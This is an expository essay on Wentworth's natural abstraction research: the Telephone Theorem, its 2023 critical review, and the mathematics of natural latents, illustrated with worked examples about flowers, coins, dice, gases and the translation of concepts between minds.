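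The definition leaves the agent little choice of Y, so it might lead different agents to the same concepts, but someone still has to decide which variables count as near. Details can also matter unexpectedly. One reader gave the example of row hammer, an attack on computer memory that exploits electrical effects programmers normally ignore.

### A game of telephone

Wentworth's main result of 2021, *The Telephone Theorem*, treats the physical world like the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line and it usually arrives garbled. For example, information about a toaster's temperature has to pass through many layers of air to reach a distant thermometer. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes everything on one side of it independent of everything on the other. M0 is the original message, and M1, M2 and so on are the successive layers.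 The argument has three steps.

1. A layer can't contain more information about M0 than the layer before it did, so the mutual information I(M0;Mn) never rises.
2. Mutual information can't fall below zero.
3. The amount must therefore settle towards some limit, and far along the chain each step loses almost nothing.

Suppose each player in a game of telephone passes on a yes-or-no message and gets it wrong 10% of the time. The second player has 0.53 bits of information about the original message, but after ten steps only 0.008 bits remain, and after twenty about 0.0001. If the players also pass on the message's length without error, the length is preserved through any number of steps. Wentworth summarizes this by saying that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

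The theorem also describes what carries the surviving information. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* includes the key lemma that M1 and M2 contain equal amounts of information about M0 exactly when any values of M1 and M2 that can occur together give the same distribution over M0. In that case, some quantity has the same value whether it is calculated from M1 or from M2. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. For the balls bouncing in a box, or the molecules of a gas, the layers are the states of the system at successive moments, and the constraints include conservation of energy and of the number of particles.

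Wentworth illustrates a loophole with pieces of string. Someone cuts two new strings to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of the new ones, and continues. Every cut has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. After 100 generations, the typical error in a single string's length is 10σ. But the typical error in the average length of a generation never exceeds σ, because the number of strings doubles each time and most of the new errors cancel. Some information about the original length therefore survives forever, even though no quantity passes exactly from one generation to the next and the averages of successive generations only get closer together.

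### When small summaries exist

The Telephone Theorem doesn't determine how large the surviving summary is. Wentworth hoped to learn more about its size, and about how to compute summaries, from an older theorem about sufficient statistics.

For a coin, one number is a sufficient summary of any number of flips. For a bell curve with unknown centre and width, two numbers are enough, the mean and the variance of the sample. But for a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails, a sufficient summary has to keep essentially every value. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, and independently Pitman and Darmois, found what distinguishes these cases. With independent draws from one distribution, a summary of fixed size is possible only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family:

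P(x | θ) = h(x) × exp(u(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here g(x) is a short list of numbers calculated from one draw, u(θ) is a list of the same length calculated from the parameter, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of many draws is the product of such expressions. Multiplying them adds their exponents, so the total of g over all the draws is a sufficient summary. For a coin, g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the total is the number of heads.

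One technical condition of the theorem is that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum violate this condition, and the largest one seen is sufficient even though the distributions don't form an exponential family. Another condition is that the summary must be a smooth function of the data. Otherwise, a single number made by interleaving the digits of a thousand numbers would count as a small summary.

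The assumption of independent draws is the most restrictive for a theory of abstraction, because parts of the world affect each other. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth replaces it with sparseness, meaning that each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of D numbers is sufficient, most of the variables must still fit the exponential form, and the exceptions lie in a limited number of neighbourhoods. In a network wired like a simple electronic circuit, there are fewer than 36D exceptions, so a ten-number summary of a million variables allows fewer than 360. *KPD is a weak obstruction* proposes a different alternative to independence, arguing that compact summaries are possible outside the exponential family if an agent's conclusions don't depend on the order of the data.

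Wentworth's theorem assumes that a small summary exists and derives the form of the distribution. He suspected that abstractions generally lead to a distribution of this form, in which the details of a system are as random as its abstractions allow, much as the molecules of a gas are once its energy and volume are fixed. If so, abstractions would be much easier to compute. *Maxent and Abstractions*, from May 2022, gives two partial arguments for this conjecture. The first builds on the Telephone Theorem to argue that passing through many layers should randomise everything except the conserved quantities. The second applies the generalised theorem, assuming that the system has far fewer conserved quantities than variables. Wentworth described the first argument as "hand-wavy" and listed gaps in the second.

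### The 2023 review

In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner published a review of Wentworth's programme that included formal proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which Wentworth had only sketched. They had few complaints about the mathematics but thought the theorems supported much less than readers might assume.

Their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, uses the Telephone Theorem as a case study. The theorem identifies a quantity, the probability distribution over the original message given the current layer, but does not limit its size. If every layer copied every detail perfectly, the theorem would still hold and there would be no small summary. Wentworth had nevertheless cited it as a reason to believe that distant parts of a system interact through small summaries, which is the physical claim of the natural abstraction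 hypothesis. The appendix also warns against reading "deterministic constraint" literally, since, as with the strings, the constraint may have probability zero of holding exactly at every step.

Another objection is that the theorem concerns infinite distances, whereas useful abstractions exist at intermediate ones. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it has no detectable effect in another galaxy. At infinite distance, the theorem might discard almost every concept people use. A reader of Wentworth's original post pointed out that the theorem keeps the message M0 fixed and moves the observer further away, so it doesn't show that a single summary of a nearby object is enough to predict many different things far away.

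By the time of the review, Wentworth had also defined abstractions by redundancy. Suppose one repeatedly picks a variable and redraws it at random, given the current values of all the others. Information about the starting state is redundant if it survives indefinitely. A gear's rotation survives because every patch of the gear reveals it, but the motion of a single atom is lost. Chan, Lang and Jenner found that the claims connecting this definition with the Telephone Theorem rested on proof sketches. They also noted that if a system contains exactly two copies of every variable, all of its information survives, however trivial. Redrawing several variables at once would avoid this, but it requires choosing how many to redraw.

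The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem held up when they checked it, but its link to abstraction did not. Wentworth told them that the proof he had hoped for was wrong, and that he now thought the statement itself had an 80% chance of being false.

Two of their objections apply to all of these definitions. One is that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose the positions of two particles follow bell curves of equal width with a correlation of 0.8, which gives them 0.74 bits of mutual information. A physicist could equally well describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which are independent. This change of variables removes the shared information that was supposed to be the abstraction. Wentworth replied that physics gives a reason to prefer variables that describe small regions of space, because interactions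 are local. The reviewers were doubtful, since the centre of mass is also a reasonable variable to use.

Their other general objection is that information theory ignores how a mind encodes its information. An encrypted message has complete mutual information with the original if the encryption is reversible, but someone without the key can't use it. Two minds could therefore share a concept by every measure in this theory even if neither could ever find the translation between their encodings. This is close to Quine's worry about reinterpretations that exist but nobody can find. Wentworth agreed entirely and said encoding had become his main research topic.

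The reviewers were also concerned about the lack of experiments, because Wentworth had started the programme to test the hypothesis. He reported that attempts to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, had basically failed. An attempt using an image-generating network had worked "quite well", but he had not written it up.

Later work has made the most progress on the problem of infinite distances. The appendix sketches a newer version of the Telephone Theorem that needs no chain. Take a target Y and n variables that carry information about it, and remove them one at a time. The total information lost about Y can't exceed its entropy, H(Y), so at least one removal must lose no more than H(Y)/n. With a 10-bit target and 1,000 variables, some removal loses at most 0.01 bits. The variable removed at that step adds almost nothing about Y to what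 the remaining variables provide. This result holds for a finite number of variables, but it is weak because that step might come only after all the information about Y is gone.

In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth proposed a new theorem to replace the Telephone Theorem as the foundation of his theory. It uses only T rounds of the redrawing process. In each round, a random change can affect only a variable's immediate neighbours, so after T rounds it has spread at most T steps through the network. Variables more than 2T steps apart therefore share no random changes, so they are exactly independent given the starting state, even at a finite distance. However, the starting state has as many variables as the system itself, so the theorem again does not show that a small summary exists.

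Wentworth and Lorell next developed the theory of natural latents, which applies to any finite set of observables and allows for errors measured in bits. The theory still depends on how someone divides the world into observables and treats an encrypted copy of a concept as equivalent to the original.

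## Natural latents: what separate parts of the world share

A natural latent contains the information that several observables have in common and nothing that is private to one of them. Wentworth and Lorell define it by two conditions. For two observables X1 and X2 and a latent Λ, these are:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines Λ. There are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), so H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0.

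With more than two observables, all of them must be independent given Λ, and each must determine Λ. Real latents usually meet these conditions only approximately. The mediation error for two observables is I(X1;X2|Λ), the number of bits they still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one observable. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* sets out this strict, or deterministic, version of the definition. A weaker, stochastic version allows latents that the observables don't determine.

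*A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Suppose we divide height and colour into ten bands each. Tulips occupy the five shortest height bands and the five reddest colour bands, and sunflowers occupy the other five of each. If all 50 possible combinations are equally likely, height has an entropy of log2 10, or 3.32 bits. Knowing the colour reduces this to log2 5, or 2.32 bits, so height and colour have 1 bit of mutual information. Three candidate latents for this field perform very differently.

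| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact height and colour bands | 0 | 2.32 |
| A constant, the same for every plant | 1 | 0 |
| The species | 0 | 0 |

The complete description mediates because it leaves nothing about the plant to learn, but it isn't redundant, since nobody can work out the exact colour from the height. A constant is redundant, since anyone can recover a value that never changes, but it explains none of the correlation. The species satisfies both conditions because either measurement reveals it and, within one species, the height gives no further clue to the colour.

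The beetles discussed earlier meet the redundancy condition less well. Their kind mediates between their features, but a single feature leaves about 0.84 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1 bit, about which of the two kinds a beetle belongs to. If the observables are instead two groups of five features each, one group leaves about 0.44 bits. Redundancy is a demanding condition, and how well a latent meets it depends on how much each observable includes.

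### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem connects two latents that may come from different models. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and another latent, Λ′, is redundant between them, then Λ determines Λ′. Their intuition is that Λ acts like a pipe, because mediation means that information can pass between X1 and X2 only through Λ. Both observables contain Λ′, so Λ′ must have gone through the pipe and can be read from it.

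The proof for the exact case is short.

1. Fix any value of Λ. By mediation, X1 and X2 are now independent, so anything calculated from X1 is independent of anything calculated from X2.
2. In particular, f1(X1) is independent of f2(X2). By redundancy, both of these are equal to Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself.
3. If Λ′ takes some value with probability q, independence from itself requires q = q × q, so q is either 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

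The theorem also holds when the conditions are only nearly true. Let m be the mediation error of Λ and r the redundancy error of Λ′. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ has two parts:

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|Λ,X1) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ).

The first part is at most H(Λ′|X1), and therefore at most r. The second part can only grow if X2 is considered along with Λ′, which gives

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ m + r.

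The last step uses the fact that X1 can't provide more information about Λ′ than the uncertainty X2 leaves. Adding the two parts gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + 2r.

Wentworth and Lorell derive the same bound using diagrams. They start with Λ pointing to the observables X1 and X2, attach a copy of Λ′ to each observable, which adds at most r bits of error per copy, and then remove the observables.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

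Three results follow for a latent Λ that satisfies both conditions exactly.

Because Λ is redundant, every other latent that explains the connection between X1 and X2 determines it. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator. In the field of flowers, someone might explain the correlation by a plant's exact height, exact colour or full genetic sequence, and each of these determines the species.

Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant latent, so it is the most information that one can work out from each observable alone. For example, one can tell from either of two distant regions of a gas whether its temperature is above 50°C, and anyone who knows the temperature also knows this.

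Finally, if two latents over the same observables are both natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information, though they may express it in different variables. For an ideal gas, pressure and temperature determine density, and density and temperature determine pressure, so pressure and temperature together are the same latent as density and temperature. When the conditions hold only approximately, knowing one natural latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about the other, where m belongs to the known latent and r to the one being recovered.

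The size of an exact natural latent is also fixed. Since X1 already determines Λ, adding Λ to X1 doesn't change what it shares with X2, and

I(X1;X2) = I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(Λ) + 0.

The entropy of the latent equals the mutual information of the observables, which is 1 bit for the flowers. Neither condition alone guarantees this. In discussing the looser version of their theory, Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future day. It mediates between flips of the coin, but the strict version excludes this latent because nobody can recover the rainfall from the flips.

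Causal states and minimal sufficient statistics are also smallest summaries, but each keeps the information one thing gives about another, while a natural latent treats its observables symmetrically. The redundancy condition makes this symmetry possible. It is also why natural latents often don't exist, since the smallest mediator may not be recoverable from either observable alone.

### When a natural latent exists

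Redundancy requires f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, meaning that some feature of the first observable always equals some feature of the second. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation requires the observables to be independent given the value of that shared feature. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some feature meets both conditions.

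If X1 and X2 have finitely many values, we can look for a natural latent by drawing a point for each value of X1 and each value of X2, then connecting two points with a line if those values can occur together. In the field of flowers, this produces two separate networks, one for tulips and one for sunflowers. A redundant latent must have the same value at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout each connected network, so the label of the network is the largest redundant latent. It always exists, and according to *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) it is unique up to relabelling. If X1 and X2 are independent within each network, the label is a natural latent. Otherwise, no exact natural latent exists.

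Most distributions have no exact natural latent. If every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, however rarely, all the points belong to one network and the only redundant latent is a constant. A constant mediates between X1 and X2 only if they are independent. A ten-by-ten table of probabilities filled in at random would almost certainly have no entry that is exactly zero. X1 and X2 would almost certainly not be independent either, because a table of that size has 99 free numbers and independence leaves only 18. Unless X1 and X2 are independent, an exact natural latent therefore requires some combinations of their values to be impossible. Wentworth explained to a reader that if one region of a gas at equilibrium indicates 10°C, the probability that another indicates 20°C must be approximately zero.

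Information theorists had studied both halves of the definition decades earlier. In the 1970s, Péter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables have in common by the entropy of the largest redundant latent, and Aaron Wyner measured it by the smallest mediator. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, say that a latent "perfectly resolves" two variables when it satisfies the same two conditions as an exact natural latent. They were interested in cryptography, where two parties want to generate related random data without learning too much about each other's. The Gács-Körner measure is never more than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never less. Either measure equals the mutual information only if the largest redundant latent also mediates (*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms*,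 2017). So if the two measures differ, there is no exact natural latent.

One of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's examples shows how fragile the exact condition is. Two variables each have four values, which form two blocks of two. If the variables always fall in matching blocks, the block is a natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit. Now suppose they fall in different blocks 1% of the time. They still have 0.92 bits of mutual information, but every combination of values is now possible, so the largest redundant latent is a constant with an entropy of zero. Banerjee (2015), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information*, stresses that the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0 for any nonzero probability of a mismatch.

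Allowing for errors avoids the sudden drop. If the latent is the block that X1 falls in, the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.08 bits, which is the remaining uncertainty about the block for someone who sees only X2. Nearly all latents useful in practice are approximate in this way.

A third observable can also rule out a natural latent. In Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of redundancy, any small patch of a picture of a bicycle reveals the bicycle's colour. Suppose there are three such patches, and two of them also show a wall of unknown colour. Those two share information about the wall, so any mediator must include the wall's colour. But a redundant latent can't include it, because the third patch doesn't reveal it. The three patches therefore have no natural latent, although the first two have one, consisting of both colours.

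### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of an approximate case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the flips, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables X1 and X2, the bias is Λ, and the median of the first batch is Λ′.

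Given the bias, all flips are independent, so the mediation error is exactly zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch determines it only approximately, because the two medians differ about 1.8% of the time. To find the redundancy error, let N1 and N2 be the numbers of heads in the two batches. N2 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000, and

P(N1 | N2) = (1001/2001) × C(1000, N1) × C(1000, N2) / C(2000, N1 + N2),

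where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up these probabilities for N1 below 500, and for N1 of 500 or more, gives the probability of each median. The average entropy over all values of N2 is 0.058 bits.

The paper includes a rough check of this figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range contains 6% of the possible biases, and the doubt there is at most 1 bit, which suggests an answer near 0.06 bits.

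The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, only one of the two redundancy errors applies, and the bound improves to 0.058. Calculating the uncertainty directly from the biases gives about 0.041 bits. The general bound is therefore about three times the directly calculated value, which is reasonably close for a result that doesn't use any properties of coins.

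The median is redundant but is far from being a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits and the median accounts for less than one of them. The total number of heads in all 2,000 flips is a minimal sufficient statistic for the bias, so it keeps more information than the median, but given the total, the batches share even more, about 5.1 bits. This happens because someone who knows the total and the number of heads in the first batch can subtract to find the exact number in the second. Wentworth and Lorell warn about the same problem with dice, where the exact frequencies of all the rolls reveal the last roll to anyone who has seen the others. They describe mistakes of this kind as the most subtle difficulty in using natural latents.

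A natural latent must therefore be somewhat imprecise. Suppose Λ is the share of heads in the first batch, recorded only as one of ten equal ranges (0–10%, 10–20%, and so on). The mediation error falls to about 1 bit, compared with 2.9 for the median, but the redundancy error rises to 0.44 bits because the batches may now disagree near any of nine boundaries. Narrower ranges would reduce the first error and increase the second. Longer batches make each estimate more precise, but they also share more information, so the trade-off remains. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that the bias "to reasonable precision" is a natural latent therefore depends heavily on what precision counts as reasonable.

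### Why halves work better than single rolls

The same paper considers 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias. If each roll is a separate observable, the bias mediates between the rolls, but it isn't redundant in the strict sense, because a single roll provides only about half a bit of information about the bias.

*A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* distinguishes strong redundancy from a weak form, which requires only that one can recover the latent from all the observables but one. For example, any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. The weak form gives a poor guarantee, because the bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove for many observables grows with their number. If each of 1,000 rolls added an error of only 0.01 bits, the total error would be 10 bits, while the two halves of the sequence share only 12 or 13 bits.

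Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another avoids this. The bound then contains one mediation error, which is zero, and two redundancy errors, however many rolls there are. If the chance of a six is near one in six, the estimate from each half is typically within 1.7 percentage points of the true value. The die is the same in both descriptions, so dividing the rolls too finely can hide a latent that a coarser division reveals.

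### Temperature and conserved quantities

Of the examples, temperature fits the definition best. For a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, the observables are the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two separate regions. Each region reveals the temperature, and Wentworth and Lorell expect that once the temperature is known, the details of one region provide almost no information about those of the other. They offer this as an intuitive example and calculate no errors for it.

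Falcioni, Villamaina and colleagues (2011), in *Estimate of temperature and its uncertainty in small systems*, work out how precise such an estimate can be by treating the temperature as an unknown parameter, as a statistician treats the bias of a coin. For a gas of n single atoms, their formulas imply a typical relative error of about 1/√(1.5n). At room temperature, 100 atoms give the temperature to within about 24 degrees, and a million atoms give it to within a quarter of a degree. A cubic millimetre of gas at ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^16 atoms, enough to give the temperature to within two millionths of a degree. Redundancy is therefore nearly perfect for any region large enough to see, if the temperature is rounded to a sensible precision, but it fails for a region of a few dozen atoms.

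Mediation is also an approximation. Falcioni and colleagues note that the parts of an isolated system aren't independent, because their energies must add up to a fixed total, as with the total number of heads. With many parts, physicists can replace the fixed total with a common temperature and treat the parts as independent. In very small systems, it even matters whether one estimates temperature or its inverse. Zhang, Fei and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Temperature in Finite-sized System*, find that the best estimates of the two correspond to different definitions of entropy. So the equivalence between two ways of expressing a latent is exact in the theory but needs some care when each observable contains little data.

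Observables can also be separated in time. For example, a fly is in a house with two rooms and a door that is almost always shut. The two observables are its position now and its position an hour from now. An hour is long enough for the fly to wander all over a room, so given the room, the first position doesn't help predict the second. Each position also reveals the room. If the fly has a one in a thousand chance of changing rooms within the hour, using its current room as the latent gives a redundancy error of about 0.011 bits.

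Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a Markov chain with separated timescales. After a suitable number of steps, one component of the state is almost certainly unchanged and the rest is thoroughly randomised. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. One second is too short for the fly example, because the fly is still close to where it started and the room doesn't mediate between its earlier and later positions. Several years is too long, because the fly may be in either room regardless of where it started.

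Energy in an isolated gas is conserved in the same way but for much longer. The Telephone Theorem covers the energy but not the fly's room, because information about the room is eventually lost. Natural latents can describe both, which answers part of the 2023 reviewers' objection about infinite distances.

### What dogs share

Wentworth also applies the definition to everyday kinds such as dogs. If we treat each dog as an observable and the general properties of dogs as the latent, strict redundancy fails, because a dog that has lost a leg would suggest that dogs have three legs.

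Wentworth's solution is to treat a large random group of dogs, say 10,000, as a single observable. A group that large estimates the frequency of a common trait to within about half a percentage point, so any group reveals nearly the same general properties. Given those properties, one group should provide little further information about another. The general properties of dogs would then be an approximate natural latent between groups. A reader had worried that redundancy permits only universal generalisations, citing average differences in niceness between men and women, which nobody could learn from one man and one woman. Wentworth replied that the average must be stable, but individuals can vary a lot.

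This would help explain how people who have met different dogs can mean the same thing by "dog", but the argument is informal in several places. Nobody has written down a probability distribution over dogs, so the errors in bits that the theorem requires cannot be calculated. Two large random groups may also contain many dogs of the same breed or litter, whose extra resemblance weakens mediation. Wentworth expects most dogs to be nearly independent of most others, which is plausible, but he has not measured it. The uniqueness result also applies only to latents over the same observables, and two people usually see different dogs. Extending it to them assumes that each person's experience resembles a large random sample, which is not true of a child who has met five dogs.

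The definition also starts from groups of dogs, which Wentworth relies on clustering to identify. This procedure involves two kinds of natural latent. The general properties of dogs are a latent between groups of dogs, and the fact that a particular animal is a dog is a latent between its own features, like the species of a flower. One can tell that it is a dog from its face, its bark or its genome alone, and knowing this removes much of the correlation between them.

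The latent between groups of dogs includes more than any person's idea of a dog. Large groups of dogs share a typical genome, yet people used the concept of a dog for thousands of years without knowing that genomes existed. Wentworth suggests that people organise their thinking around such a latent without knowing its full value, and he considers why this is useful an open question.

For the latent within a single animal, strict redundancy fails if the observables are atoms because, as a reader pointed out, you can't tell from any single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog. Wentworth agreed that the strict condition is too strong for most everyday abstractions. The weak condition is too lenient, since a person can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. He would like a condition in between, for example that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the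 dog. The simplest version of this fails because a message can be encoded so that it can be recovered completely from any 2% of the pieces but not at all from fewer. Each piece of such a code must hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the pieces might rule these codes out, but he had not proved this.

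## When one mind's concept must appear in another's

Natural latents are meant for comparing the concepts of two minds. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses. Their theorem has two premises:

1. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observables, X1 and X2.
2. Alice has a latent ΛA that mediates between X1 and X2, and Bob has a latent ΛB that also mediates between them.

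Given these premises, every latent that Bob could have determines ΛA if and only if ΛA is natural.

Both premises are about what the agents believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. Two astronomers who share a mistaken model of the planets can translate each other's concepts as reliably as two who share a correct one.

### The two halves of the proof

The "if" half follows from the earlier theorem that any mediator determines any redundant latent. ΛA is redundant because it is natural, and Bob's latent ΛB is a mediator, so ΛB determines ΛA.

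To prove the "only if" half, we assume that ΛA is a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator he uses, and then consider two unusual mediators.

1. Bob may use X1 itself as his latent. For someone who already knows X1, learning X2 adds nothing about X1, so X1 counts as a mediator between X1 and X2.
2. The guarantee has to cover this choice, so X1 determines ΛA.
3. Bob may also use X2 as his latent, so X2 determines ΛA as well.
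4. Each observable alone therefore determines ΛA, which is the redundancy condition. ΛA mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

In the field of tulips and sunflowers, suppose Alice's latent is a plant's exact height and colour. Her latent mediates, but if Bob uses only the height, he can't reconstruct hers because he lacks 2.32 bits of information about the colour. If Alice's latent is the species instead, Bob's latent must include it.

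The second premise has to include Alice's own latent because translatability alone doesn't make a latent useful. A constant is a function of anything Bob could use, but it carries no information. Mediation ensures that Alice's latent contains everything the two observables share.

The theorem also holds approximately when the redundancy condition has some error. Suppose the redundancy error of ΛA is r bits and Bob's latent mediates exactly. By the earlier bound, Bob has at most 2r bits of uncertainty about ΛA. If he uses the observable that is less informative about ΛA as his latent, his uncertainty is exactly r bits. The worst-case translation loss is therefore between r and 2r bits.

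*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the "if" half by algebra instead of diagrams. It also raises a philosophical doubt about whether the two latents can legitimately be given a joint probability distribution, since they belong to different models. In the exact case, a joint distribution is harmless because ΛA is a function of X1 and Bob's model already relates X1 to ΛB. The post itself suggests replacing the random variables with particular strings of data, and entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces a string.

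### The bias in Bob's urn

The theorem applies to the original Alice and Bob, who predicted 1,000 rolls of a die, Alice using a bias and Bob using an urn. Let X1 be the first 500 rolls and X2 the last 500. Alice's latent is the bias, rounded coarsely enough that either half nearly always reveals it. Bob's is the contents of his urn after 500 rolls. The urn mediates exactly, because in his model the early rolls affect the later ones only through the balls they added. The theorem therefore implies that the urn comes close to determining Alice's rounded bias, and it does, because the proportions of balls in it are a good estimate of the bias.

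Translation in the other direction fails. The urn records exactly how often each face came up in the first 500 rolls. There are about 2.7 × 10^11 possible records, all equally likely, so identifying the right one takes 38 bits. The last 500 rolls supply only 12 or 13 of those bits, so the urn is far from redundant. Even someone who knew the bias perfectly couldn't work out how many sixes the urn had recorded.

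*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the same asymmetry when Bob is a neural network. A researcher examines the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, using the first 100 rolls and the next 100 as two batches. Activations that mediate between the batches must encode the bias, perhaps along with much else. The bias determines any activations that the researcher can estimate from either batch alone, but these may encode only part of it, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations that meet both conditions carry approximately the same information as the bias.

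### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem proves that a translation exists but does not provide one. Someone who can run Bob's model can translate a value of ΛB by generating an example of X1 from that value and reading Alice's latent from the example. In the exact case, every example generated from the same value gives the same answer. The procedure requires knowing which of Bob's internal variables make up ΛB and being able to run his model from them. Without that, his latent may be unreadable to others even though a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

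Bob can also contain Alice's concept without using it. If his latent is X1 itself, he has kept a raw record of what he saw, and that record contains the species only in the way a photograph of the plant does. On the view that a concept is an ability, Bob may not have the concept in this case.

The rest of Bob's latent is another problem. In the comments on *Towards a less bullshit model of semantics*, a 2024 post on what words refer to, a reader objected to looking only for content that translates easily. The reader argued that if Alice can't make sense of a key step in Bob's reasoning, she should conclude that she has failed to understand him. Wentworth agreed that AIs may well use many alien concepts and that, if so, those will be the hardest part, but he thinks researchers need to understand the shareable concepts first. That may be the right order, but someone who has found "tree" and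 "person" inside a machine still doesn't know what other concepts the machine uses.

### Nearly the same predictions

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly about the observables X1 and X2. They may have learned from different sources and disagree about everything else. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows what can go wrong without exact agreement.

A channel takes in a million random bits, X1, and puts out another million, X2. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input. Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion. The divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with two million bits of data. Yet the whole million-bit string is a natural latent for Alice, while a constant is a natural latent for Bob,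 with errors of only about a billionth of a bit.

A reader replied that two such agents live in very different worlds, and that a human and an AI trained on similar data probably wouldn't differ in this way. He also doubted that a realistic agent would look for one latent that covers both possibilities. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate set of concepts for each. If Alice and Bob did that, they would have the same two sets and disagree only about which to rely on.

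*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* partly solves the problem of agents who weigh the same models differently. Suppose a firm predicts share prices by averaging several models, and "market conditions" is a natural latent between different groups of companies. If it remains natural however the firm changes the weights, it is approximately natural under each model. The latent would fail this test if one of the models returned random prices.

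Exact agreement is rare even between near-identical learners. For the semantics post, Lorell ran one clustering algorithm twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 irises. The cluster labels had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, and knowing a flower's label in one run left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. The labels therefore translate well between runs, but the theorem doesn't fully explain why, because the two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers.

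### The same parts

Both runs received the same four measurements, and the theorem similarly requires Alice and Bob to divide what they predict into the same X1 and X2. Either may represent a part in an unusual way, as long as no information moves from one part to the other.

The 2023 reviewers' example of two particles showed that a change of variables can remove shared information, and the same can happen with the flowers. Suppose Bob's two observables are a plant's species and the plant's position within that species' range of heights and colours. These are independent, so a constant is a natural latent for Bob, while Alice's natural latent is the species.

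Wentworth extends his earlier reply about small regions of space by assuming that agents will converge on which things are near each other, even if they describe each region differently. A reader of *Towards a less bullshit model of semantics* questioned whether they would agree even on this, since two people in one room see it from different angles. People may describe the room from no particular viewpoint mainly because this helps them communicate, and a system built only to predict its own sensory input would not need to do this for that reason. Wentworth said he had not thought of this. It seems reasonable to assume that a human and a robot in the same street will agree on what is near what, but much less so for a system that has learned about streets by reading.

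### A complete explanation

Bob's latent also has to explain all the dependence between X1 and X2. He can always meet this condition by using X1 itself as his latent, but the theorem then shows only that X1 contains Alice's latent, which she already knew. The guarantee is informative when Bob's mediator is much smaller than the observables, and the theorem doesn't ensure that he has a small one.

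A complete explanation can also take a lot of memory. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a random bit and a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The two share 0.53 bits of information, but any latent that fully explains the connection must hold at least 0.87 bits about them. A mind with little memory may reasonably settle for an incomplete explanation. If it leaves m bits unexplained, up to m bits of a perfectly redundant latent can be missing from its model. In the field-of-flowers example, a Bob whose only latent is a constant leaves 1 bit unexplained, and the bit missing from his model is the species.

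### Minds that are not Bayesian

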